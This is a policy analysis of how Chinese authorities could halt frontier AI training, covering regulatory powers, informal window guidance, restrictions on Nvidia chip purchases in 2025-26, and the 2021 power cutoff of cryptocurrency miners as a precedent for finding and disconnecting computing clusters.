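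China's most important new AI rule of 2026 concerns exports. On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. It invited comments until November 15 but required companies to register such exports at once, including any already under way. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, much like an American "is informed" letter, though registering is less onerous than obtaining a license. The rule could help stop a lab from moving its model weights abroad during a halt, but it does not restrict training inside China.

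| Power | Public AI service | Training before release |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Registration; suspension for serious or uncorrected violations | Excluded |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2026 | Fines, suspension of business, loss of license | Only through breaches of general security duties |
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Indirect | Some projects, mainly through the developer's own committee |
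| Emergency Response Law | Can stop operations in an emergency | Can stop operations in an emergency |
| Export registration, 2026 | Does not cover online access from abroad | Covers transfers abroad, not the training itself |
| Window guidance | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, if officials know about the run |

### Who would act

The Cyberspace Administration would probably issue any order about a public AI service. The agency is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, argued in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that this dual role makes it unclear how far ordinary administrative law constrains the agency.

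The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecom companies and firms that rent out servers. It could threaten Alibaba's cloud license, but a lab that uses only its own machines generally does not need one, so this would not work against DeepSeek's own cluster. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the country's computing network and sets rules for reviewing the energy use of large projects, which gives it more influence over new data centers than over those already running. Provincial governments carry out much of the approval and inspection work and could send staff to a data center.

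These agencies often get companies to comply without publishing an order. In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. Such instructions are called window guidance, and companies usually follow them because they depend on the same officials for licenses, approvals and contracts. Officials have also issued window guidance on buying Nvidia chips.

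The state also has people inside some companies. In 2021, three state entities, including a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary through a jointly owned company and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The state has a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. ByteDance's state-appointed director cannot outvote the other two, and officials seem to have wanted these stakes mainly to supervise online content. In a training halt, the stakes would mainly help officials find out what the companies were doing.

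Party committees may matter more. Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organize, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have committees. A private company's committee has no general legal right to overrule the board, but it gives officials a direct way to pass on an instruction. A state company's committee discusses major decisions before the board does.

Window guidance also lets companies object to proposed rules. In July 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai met the authorities to discuss limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The October proposal was much milder. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that foreigners could keep using even restricted models through apps and online interfaces, and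 that companies would get nearly automatic permission to publish models. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies. It may never have intended stricter rules, but the companies had three months to object before it published anything.

### Suspending a customer, or the provider's own lab

Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the three state telecom companies all sell cloud computing and build AI models. They would suspend an outside customer much as Amazon would suspend Anthropic. Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models, is a likely example. Alibaba bought a large stake in it in 2024 and, according to the *Financial Times*, paid partly in cloud credits. Alibaba could switch off any machines that Moonshot rented from it, but this would damage Alibaba's own investment while removing a competitor to its Qwen models.

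Alibaba develops Qwen and also runs a cloud service, so ordering its cloud business to stop Qwen would in effect be a direct order to the developer, as it would be at Google. Officials would therefore need inspectors at the data centers or a way to read the machines' records independently. The same applies to Tencent and its Hunyuan models.

Huawei also designs the Ascend accelerators that Chinese labs use as an alternative to Nvidia's. With one instruction, Beijing could therefore make Huawei stop its own training, suspend its cloud customers and withhold chips from other labs. No American company except perhaps Google has all three roles and serves so many rival labs. But Beijing relies on Huawei to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and would be reluctant to interrupt that work.

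China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom would be the easiest to command because the Party and the state choose their leaders. They also host many government systems, so an order would have to specify which customers or clusters to stop.

Regulators have been cautious about disrupting cloud companies. In December 2021, the industry ministry learned that Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told it about a severe flaw the company had found in Log4j, a widely used software library. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months but did not interrupt service to its customers.

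### Whether China could halt its labs faster

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing can certainly stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that officials who already make companies test models against a list of 31 censorship risks could make them test for dangerous abilities too. This argument is persuasive for models headed for public release, but it applies less to training, because officials would first have to find the training run.

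Chinese law also makes an order harder to suspend. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a lawsuit does not normally interrupt enforcement, though a judge may suspend it to prevent irreparable harm. Anthropic obtained an injunction against the Pentagon's measures within a month, but a Chinese lab would probably not ask for a suspension.

But China has not clearly been faster to act. The Cyberspace Administration acted two days after Didi's listing, and the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about a day after Amazon's complaint. The measures differed more in how long they lasted, 18 days for Anthropic and 563 for Didi. China also has less need to find a statute that fits. This matters most for halting training, because the US executive branch may have no statute that covers it.

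Chinese officials may be slow to decide they want a halt. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a state that tolerates uncertainty until problems become highly visible, then sometimes changes course sharply, as in the earlier crackdown on technology companies. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives a similar account in *High Wire* (2024), arguing that agencies hold back until the top leaders signal concern, then compete to show their zeal. If Xi wanted a halt, agencies could act very quickly, but a regulator who spotted a danger before he did might be unable to get them to act.

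China's leaders have also given officials reasons not to inspect data centers too closely. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, they encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Local officials who have attracted a data center want it to stay busy. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how an AI treaty might fail, describes a scenario in which labs and local officials gradually persuade regulators to underreport training runs. The scenario is speculative, but when China cut off power to cryptocurrency miners in 2021, it also depended on provinces to act against businesses they had welcomed.

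The ministries also have different priorities. The Cyberspace Administration drafted the Interim Measures alone, but six other agencies, including the planning commission and the industry ministry, joined it in issuing the softer final version. Those agencies promote the industry, so they probably contributed to the exemption for research. More recently, the Administration was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The investigation evidently did not stop DeepSeek from completing registration with another agency a month later to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*).

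A halt that covered only companies would leave out the state's own projects. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes how the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory pools resources to train large models. The Cyberspace Administration could not give orders to the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission. Xi also chairs that commission, so he could stop both civilian and military work, but he would have to be willing to stop military work because of a danger that had first appeared in a commercial lab.

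No Chinese agency can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commerce Ministry accepts this in its October notice, which excludes technology already in the public domain. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity, so officials could still limit their use inside China by telling cloud companies not to host them. Officials could not control copies abroad. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy under which it will approve online service and downloadable weights separately (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*). If officials wanted the option of withdrawing a model later, they would have to intervene before DeepSeek approved the release of its weights.

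## China's instructions on buying Nvidia chips

Chinese officials spent much of 2025 and 2026 telling AI companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. Most of these orders were window guidance (informal, usually unpublished instructions), so nearly everything known about them comes from news reports citing unnamed sources. The officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead, and no lab had to stop training. Still, the companies wanted Nvidia's chips and could afford them, so the campaign is a fair test of how quickly they obey the government.

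### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to satisfy American export rules. The US government effectively banned its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then relented in mid-July. On July 15, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

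Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, according to Notebookcheck. Within a week, the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20 chips, on security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology joined the effort, which promoted Chinese chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

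Officials published only one step, which was aimed at Nvidia. On July 31, the Administration announced that it had summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or turn it off remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, which mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and cites three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

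The summons itself carried no penalty, and the fine for leaving a security flaw uncorrected was at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to Nvidia. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, 51 days after the Administration opened it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

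Accounts differ on what officials told buyers. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025) reports a meeting at which the Administration told more than a dozen companies to halt purchases. Companies may have received different instructions, which is a drawback of giving orders this way.

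The effect became visible about a month later, in late August, when The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if geopolitical problems eased, but it sold about $50 million. Beijing was only partly responsible for the shortfall, because Washington was slow to issue licenses and wanted a share of the revenue. But Kress said large orders had not arrived, and she blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

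### The RTX Pro 6000D and state-funded data centers

Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, was a workstation card that companies could also use for AI. Bloomberg reported in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) that the Administration told companies in mid-September 2025 to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The instruction came days after China found that Nvidia had violated Chinese antitrust law (Gordon, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, 2025).

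The companies obeyed within days. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* says they told their suppliers to stop all work related to the card. Reuters had reported the same week that some large companies thought the card too expensive for what it did, so the order was probably easy to follow.

The *Financial Times* first reported the September instruction as a ban on all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The order was not published, so the public could not check its scope.

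Officials then gave instructions to data center owners. Reuters reported on November 5, 2025 that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Some projects had already stopped before construction began. Reuters' sources did not identify the agency or a legal basis, but a government can attach conditions to the funding it provides.

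### Stopping the H200 at the border

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Reuters reported later that month that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. In early January, Chinese officials asked some of these companies to halt their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026).

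The US Commerce Department opened licensing on January 13. A day later, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told the agents who clear goods through ports that H200s could not enter the country. Officials had also told technology companies not to buy the chip unless they had to. Within days, makers of H200 parts paused production, the *Financial Times* reported.

Beijing took far longer to let any chips in. Reuters reported at the end of January that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand H200s, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. That month, officials told companies they could apply for limited quantities. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed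 in August under such licenses.

Most of the chips companies ordered therefore never reached the mainland. Washington had licensed ten Chinese buyers by May, and James estimates that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, or perhaps 1 million in total. Beijing intended to approve fewer than 200,000, according to The Information. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, which has its own customs service. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile had roughly the computing power that Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's lab was using at the end of 2025.

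Nvidia's reported sales to China are hard to reconcile with so large a stockpile. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported in December, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned many of the chips in Hong Kong, or the figure of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

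Kress also said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not say why or whether the stop was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It is therefore unclear how much Beijing's restrictions contributed to it.

Chinese customs had also blocked the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Chinese AI companies had been buying as a substitute for data center chips. China stopped granting import permits for it on May 15, 2026. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* found no published customs notice and no disclosed legal basis. China's Foreign Trade Law lets the government restrict imports for national security, but normally through a published catalogue.

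| Measure | Agency | Who received it | Published? | Legal basis | Time to a visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 guidance, July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration, with two other agencies | Buyers | No | None known | About a month |
| H20 summons, July 31, 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Nvidia | Yes | Three laws on cybersecurity and data | About three weeks, but the guidance overlapped |
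| RTX Pro 6000D instruction, September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Buyers | No | None known | Days |
| Ban in state-funded data centers, autumn 2025 | Not identified | Data center owners | No | None known | Probably weeks |
| H200 import ban, January 2026 | Customs | Customs agents; officials also told buyers | No | None disclosed | Days |
| RTX 5090D V2 permits, May 2026 | Customs, apparently | Importers | No | None disclosed | Permits stopped at once |

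### Exemptions, smuggling and rented computers

Beijing relaxed the rules when companies needed computing power badly enough. In September 2026, the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards they planned to buy, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By October 20, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards with a total list price above $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). A year of pressure had evidently done little to reduce their demand for Nvidia hardware. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the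 orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

Intermediaries also shipped small quantities of H200s into China unofficially, by indirect routes, according to Reuters' sources. By the end of October 2026, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that the restrictions made chips scarce, and they give smugglers a strong incentive. Also in October, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to procurement records described in ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). That purchase evaded American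 rules, but Beijing may well have approved of it.

Renting computers abroad was probably the larger outlet. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from cloud providers in Southeast Asia without importing anything, and Beijing has encouraged them to keep hardware overseas. James reports that most of each company's H200 allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That policy would seriously weaken a halt, because a lab could keep training in Malaysia while officials inspected its buildings at home.

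Under pressure from Washington, Nvidia moved in late 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented machines abroad. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Later in November, it told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO, Nvidia* (2026). Beijing could order ByteDance to stop using rented machines abroad, but would have trouble checking whether ByteDance had complied.

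### Stopping China's own chipmakers

Beijing wanted companies to replace Nvidia's chips, but a halt would have to cover the replacements too. Companies would lose more by complying with a halt because they would have to give up the work itself, not just switch chips. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were reluctant even to switch because Nvidia's chips performed better, and DeepSeek delayed a model after having trouble training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected*.

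The 2026 exemptions favored training. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy H200s to train models but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. To halt training, officials would have to reverse that policy and withhold the H200s first.

Customs officers could not stop Chinese-made chips from reaching Chinese labs, because those chips do not cross a border. The government would need to give orders to the producers, only a few of which are large. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese designers shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerators in China in 2025. Huawei accounted for roughly half of these, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip business, for another sixth. Cambricon and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, were much smaller. Because Alibaba and Baidu also own AI labs, an order to T-Head or Kunlunxin would also be an order to a lab's owner.

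Manufacturing is even more concentrated. American rules keep Chinese designers from using TSMC's most advanced production, so they depend heavily on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Beijing could reduce the supply to nearly every Chinese lab by telling SMIC to stop making accelerators. SMIC's advanced production lines also make processors for Huawei's phones, so the order would have to specify which chips to stop making. As with TSMC, chips already in production would keep deliveries going for months, so ordering Huawei to stop shipments would be faster.

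The state does not own a majority of any of these three companies:

- Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees through a union committee. Outsiders have long disputed how much control the employees have.
- Cambricon's founder, Chen Tianshi, holds a little under 30% of the shares and controls the company. An investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds around 15%.
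- SMIC's largest shareholders are state-owned, led by the telecom group that owns Datang and by the national chip investment fund, but none has a majority.

Ownership probably matters little to whether a company complies, since ByteDance and Alibaba are private and still cancelled their Nvidia orders. Huawei, Cambricon and SMIC depend on the state for contracts, investment or protection from foreign competitors, so they could hardly refuse a clear order from the top leadership. Getting the leadership to issue that order would be harder. The Nvidia campaign gave these companies new customers and served a national goal of self-sufficiency. A halt would damage both their sales and that goal, and the ministries that pushed companies toward Huawei's chips in 2025 would have to tell Huawei to stop selling them.

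### Chips already in the racks

Buyers and importers generally responded to a firm instruction within days or weeks, even when no published law supported it. But they were only giving up future purchases, and a lab still has its existing machines when deliveries stop. No report describes officials making a company switch off Nvidia chips that were running a commercial AI service or training a model.

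The rule on state-funded data centers came closest, since it required some owners to remove installed chips. It applied automatically only to sites less than 30% complete, where few machines could have been working. Officials could make exceptions for sites nearer completion, where removal would have cost more. The H20 notices of August 2025 discouraged using the chip as well as buying it, but mainly for sensitive government work. Nobody has published figures on how many machines users retired.

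Suppliers have evidence of cancelled orders, and customs officers can count the chips that cross the border. But officials can't use either to find out whether a chip bought in 2024 is still training a model. For that, they would need inspectors, usage records or data on how much electricity the chip's building uses.

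## China's power cutoff of cryptocurrency miners, 2021

In 2021, Chinese officials used electricity records to find cryptocurrency miners, most of whom mined bitcoin, and had power companies help shut them down. Officials wanted to save energy and reduce financial speculation. China had nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining that April, and most of it seems to have stopped by early July. No other government appears to have shut down so much computing so quickly.

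Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to guess the solution to a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Anyone can estimate the network's total rate of guessing, called the hashrate, from how quickly new blocks appear, so outsiders can tell within weeks whether miners in a large country have switched off.

### From higher prices to disconnection

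Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap coal power, acted first. In August 2020 its industry department told the regional power company to stop giving discounts to 21 mining farms, including one owned by the state company China Telecom, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region* (2020). In March 2021 the region decided to close its mines because it risked missing its energy-saving targets. Officials also promised to control the scale of data center construction, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021).

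The central government joined in on May 21, when Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee. The Chinese government's official account, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), mentions bitcoin mining only once, at the end of a sentence about financial risks, but provinces treated this as an instruction. Four days later, Inner Mongolia proposed severe penalties for industrial parks, data centers and private power plants that hid miners or were slow to shut them down, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). Under the proposal, officials who helped miners would also be reported to anti-corruption investigators.

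Planning officials in Changji prefecture, Xinjiang, cited the May meeting when they closed the mines in a large industrial park, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). Their legal basis was the national planning commission's rules on reviewing the energy use of investment projects.

Sichuan gave power companies the largest role. The provincial branch of State Grid, the state company that runs most of China's grid, had already identified 26 suspected mines. An order of June 18, translated in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*, required local governments to close them with the branch's help, while power companies searched their customer lists for more. The mines lost power early on June 20, according to *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (Huang, 2021).

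National rules followed in September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) summarizes a notice that the planning commission had issued jointly with ten other agencies and published on September 24.

| Order, 2021 | Who had to do what | Time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, March 9 | The region's officials: close existing mines and approve no new ones | About seven weeks, until the end of April | China Daily; Caixin |
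| State Council committee, May 21 | Government departments in general: combat bitcoin mining and trading | No deadline | Chinese government |
| Changji, Xinjiang, June 9 | Officials at the Zhundong industrial park: shut all mines | Hours, until 2 p.m. the same day | The Block |
| Qinghai, June 9 | All mining projects: close | No date reported | Huang |
| Yunnan, confirmed June 12 | Local energy departments: inspect mines and correct or close violators | Until the end of June, 18 days | Huang |
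| Sichuan, June 18 | Local governments: close 26 suspected mines | Two days | CoinDesk |
| Sichuan, June 18 | Power companies: check customers, cut off miners and report | Cut off at once; seven days to report | CoinDesk |
| Eleven national agencies, September 3 | Provinces: ban new mines and phase out old ones. Generators: stop supplying miners | Provinces set their own timetables | Xinhua |

The September notice also added 0.3 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour to the price miners paid while they were shutting down. Inner Mongolia later charged an extra 1 yuan and Sichuan an extra 2 yuan. Ordinary commercial customers there paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan in total. A mine that stayed connected would therefore struggle to make a profit if the utility knew it was mining.

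### The fall in hashrate

In early June 2021, the network's weekly average was about 150 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 150 quintillion guesses a second. By June 27 the daily figure had fallen to 57.47 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That comparison exaggerates the drop, because the network normally adds only about 144 blocks a day and chance alone typically moves a one-day estimate by 8% or more. Weekly averages, which are steadier, fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July. China had nearly half of the world's mining, so a near-total shutdown there would produce a drop of about that size. The drop is also consistent with a state tabloid's claim, cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021), that the Sichuan closures brought the share of Chinese capacity shut down to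 over 90%.

The location of the remaining machines is harder to establish. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards. A pool's operator can see the internet address each member connects from. Four pools gave Cambridge their totals by country, and Cambridge used these to estimate the distribution of the whole network. The four had only about 37% of the network's computing power (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). Three of them began in China, so the sample may have overstated China's share.

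| Share of world hashrate | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China had therefore lost a large part of its share of world mining before the ban. Cambridge's estimate of zero for August is almost certainly wrong, because miners can use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. Cambridge also estimated Germany's share at 3% and Ireland's at 2%, although it knew of no significant mines in either country.

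China's reported share jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September, or 30.5 EH/s. Cambridge doubted that miners could have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. Its figures support that doubt, because they imply that the whole network grew by only about 16 EH/s between those months, from 121 to 137 EH/s. If China had been at zero in August, the rest of the world must have lost about 14 EH/s in September, while Chinese miners were setting up abroad. It is more likely that many Chinese miners had restarted by August behind foreign addresses, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

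Miners did also move abroad. American mining rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Kazakhstan's peaked at 27 EH/s in October, before power cuts and an internet shutdown forced miners there to stop temporarily. Beijing had removed most of the mining from China for a while, but the world total had almost recovered to its level before the ban by December 21, when it reached 194 EH/s, less than six months after its low.

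### How officials found miners

A mine is easy to spot on an electricity meter because it draws about the same power day and night, and often far more than its registered business would need. Huang reported in *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'* that the national plan was to look for abnormal consumption in grid data, inspect large users in person and compile lists of mines. Officials also traced internet addresses. Forkast reported that Tianjin's planning commission sent its list of miners to the grid companies so they could add a surcharge.

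State Grid could not detect mines that bought power elsewhere. In Sichuan and Yunnan, many small hydropower plants sold directly to miners over their own lines, so neither side had to share the revenue with State Grid and local governments (The Block's *Here's what Yunnan is actually doing with bitcoin mining*). Yunnan's June inspections targeted these arrangements, not all mining. The September notice banned such plants from supplying miners through the grid or by special lines, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Yunnan ordered 246 small and midsize plants to stop supplying miners by the end of that month, and its energy authority said it had ended the practice (Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*). Sichuan shut 1,360 small hydropower stations but gave no exact reason, so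 mining may have been only part of the reason (Forkast's *Sichuan shuts 1,360 hydropower stations for suspected crypto-related checks*).

Power companies had little reason to cut off miners on their own initiative. In November 2017, a state-owned utility in Sichuan told small hydropower plants that mining was illegal and that they must stop supplying it. When the notice spread online, the company backed down and said it had no power to decide what was legal. Caixin's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017) found that six of the nine plants concerned served miners. National power-supply rules now require utilities and customers to follow state regulations and obey the grid's dispatchers, but also require utilities to serve customers without discrimination. A utility manager asked to cut off an AI lab would probably want a written government order, like the one Sichuan's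 power companies had for miners by June 2021.

Local officials were less dependable. Some had attracted mines with tax breaks and cheap power, and Sichuan's government held a meeting in early June to consider how a ban would affect its hydropower industry. A day after the city of Ya'an promised to eliminate mining within a year, the province demanded that 26 mines close in two days (Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021)). In Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, Party secretary Xiao Yi had backed a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. State media reported that he had officials falsify statistics to conceal the mining. In 2023, a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

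The planning commission announced in November 2021 that it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale mines and state-owned entities, and charge punitive prices to anyone mining on cheap household electricity (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). In Zhejiang, officials caught dozens of state-owned entities mining, according to Forkast.

The government also made data centers responsible for policing their customers. Some mines had posed as cloud computing or data center projects, according to an article on the news site Huanqiu. In 2022, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told every data center operator in the city to look for mining on its premises, stop any it found, and sign a pledge by June 25. Operators that broke the pledge risked higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Guizhou province charged newly discovered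 mines an extra 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for all the power they had already used (Forkast). Courts helped by refusing to enforce mining contracts. One Beijing court alerted Sichuan's planning commission to the mines in a case it had heard, and the province promptly had them demolished.

### The return of mining

Four years of inspections and surcharges did not keep miners out. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that China was back in third place by the end of October 2025, with 14% of the world's bitcoin mining, and that another research firm estimated its share at 15% to 20%. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports an estimate of about 145 EH/s, nearly as much as the whole world had in early June 2021. Electricity use has not grown in proportion to this computing power because newer machines make far more guesses per watt.

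Miners returned for the same reasons they had first come. Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere, and Reuters' sources said indebted local governments had built too many data centers and had spare computing power. Beijing had also never banned mining machines. Canaan, a large manufacturer of them, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A government that halted AI training but left accelerators on sale would likewise have to keep looking for new clusters.

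Inspectors returned to Xinjiang in December 2025. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, cited industry sources who said mine closures had taken as much as 100 EH/s offline. The claim rested partly on a one-day fall of about 8% in the hashrate, which chance alone could easily produce. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) estimated the loss at about 20 EH/s.

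### Cutting off an AI data center instead

The amount of power involved would not be an obstacle to an AI halt. Bitcoin mining used roughly 89 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2021, so China's share in April of that year would have been 4 to 5 gigawatts, as much as four or five campuses the size of New Carlisle. The International Energy Agency estimated that all of China's data centers used about 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 11 to 12 gigawatts, only part of it for frontier training.

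Large AI training clusters should be much easier to find than cryptocurrency mines. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can scatter a thousand of them among sheds and small power plants. The chips in a training cluster have to work together, usually in one place or a few, and a site that large needs a substantial grid connection, so the utility already knows where it is. Inference, like mining, can be spread across many small sites.

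Once officials have found a data center, they can learn less from its electricity bill than from a mine's. A mine's machines do nothing but mine, while a cloud company's building may hold a training cluster, a chatbot and a bank's records, all using power day and night. Training can cause distinctive swings in demand, since thousands of chips pause and resume together, but operators can smooth these with batteries or dummy computations. AI also has no public measure like a cryptocurrency network's hashrate, so outsiders could not use one to check an announcement by Beijing that training had stopped.

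AI hardware is harder to move than mining machines. A rack of modern accelerators can weigh over a ton and needs liquid cooling and a fast network. Miners were used to moving. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, as miners trucked machines from Xinjiang to use cheap hydropower. But an AI lab can leave its chips behind if it can rent enough machines abroad, while miners had to ship their equipment or buy more.

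Cryptocurrency mines seldom had backup generators, because a miner who loses power for a day loses only a day's income. AI data centers commonly have them, and they would delay a shutdown. A power cutoff in China, like one in the United States, would therefore need a separate order to leave the generators off.

Cutting off power to AI data centers would harm other users far more than the mining cutoff did. When Sichuan cut off its 26 mines, the main losers besides the miners were power plants with surplus electricity. Disconnecting one of Alibaba's data centers could interrupt payments, hospitals and government services. Ordering Alibaba to switch off only the relevant machines would avoid this, but would leave enforcement to its own staff.

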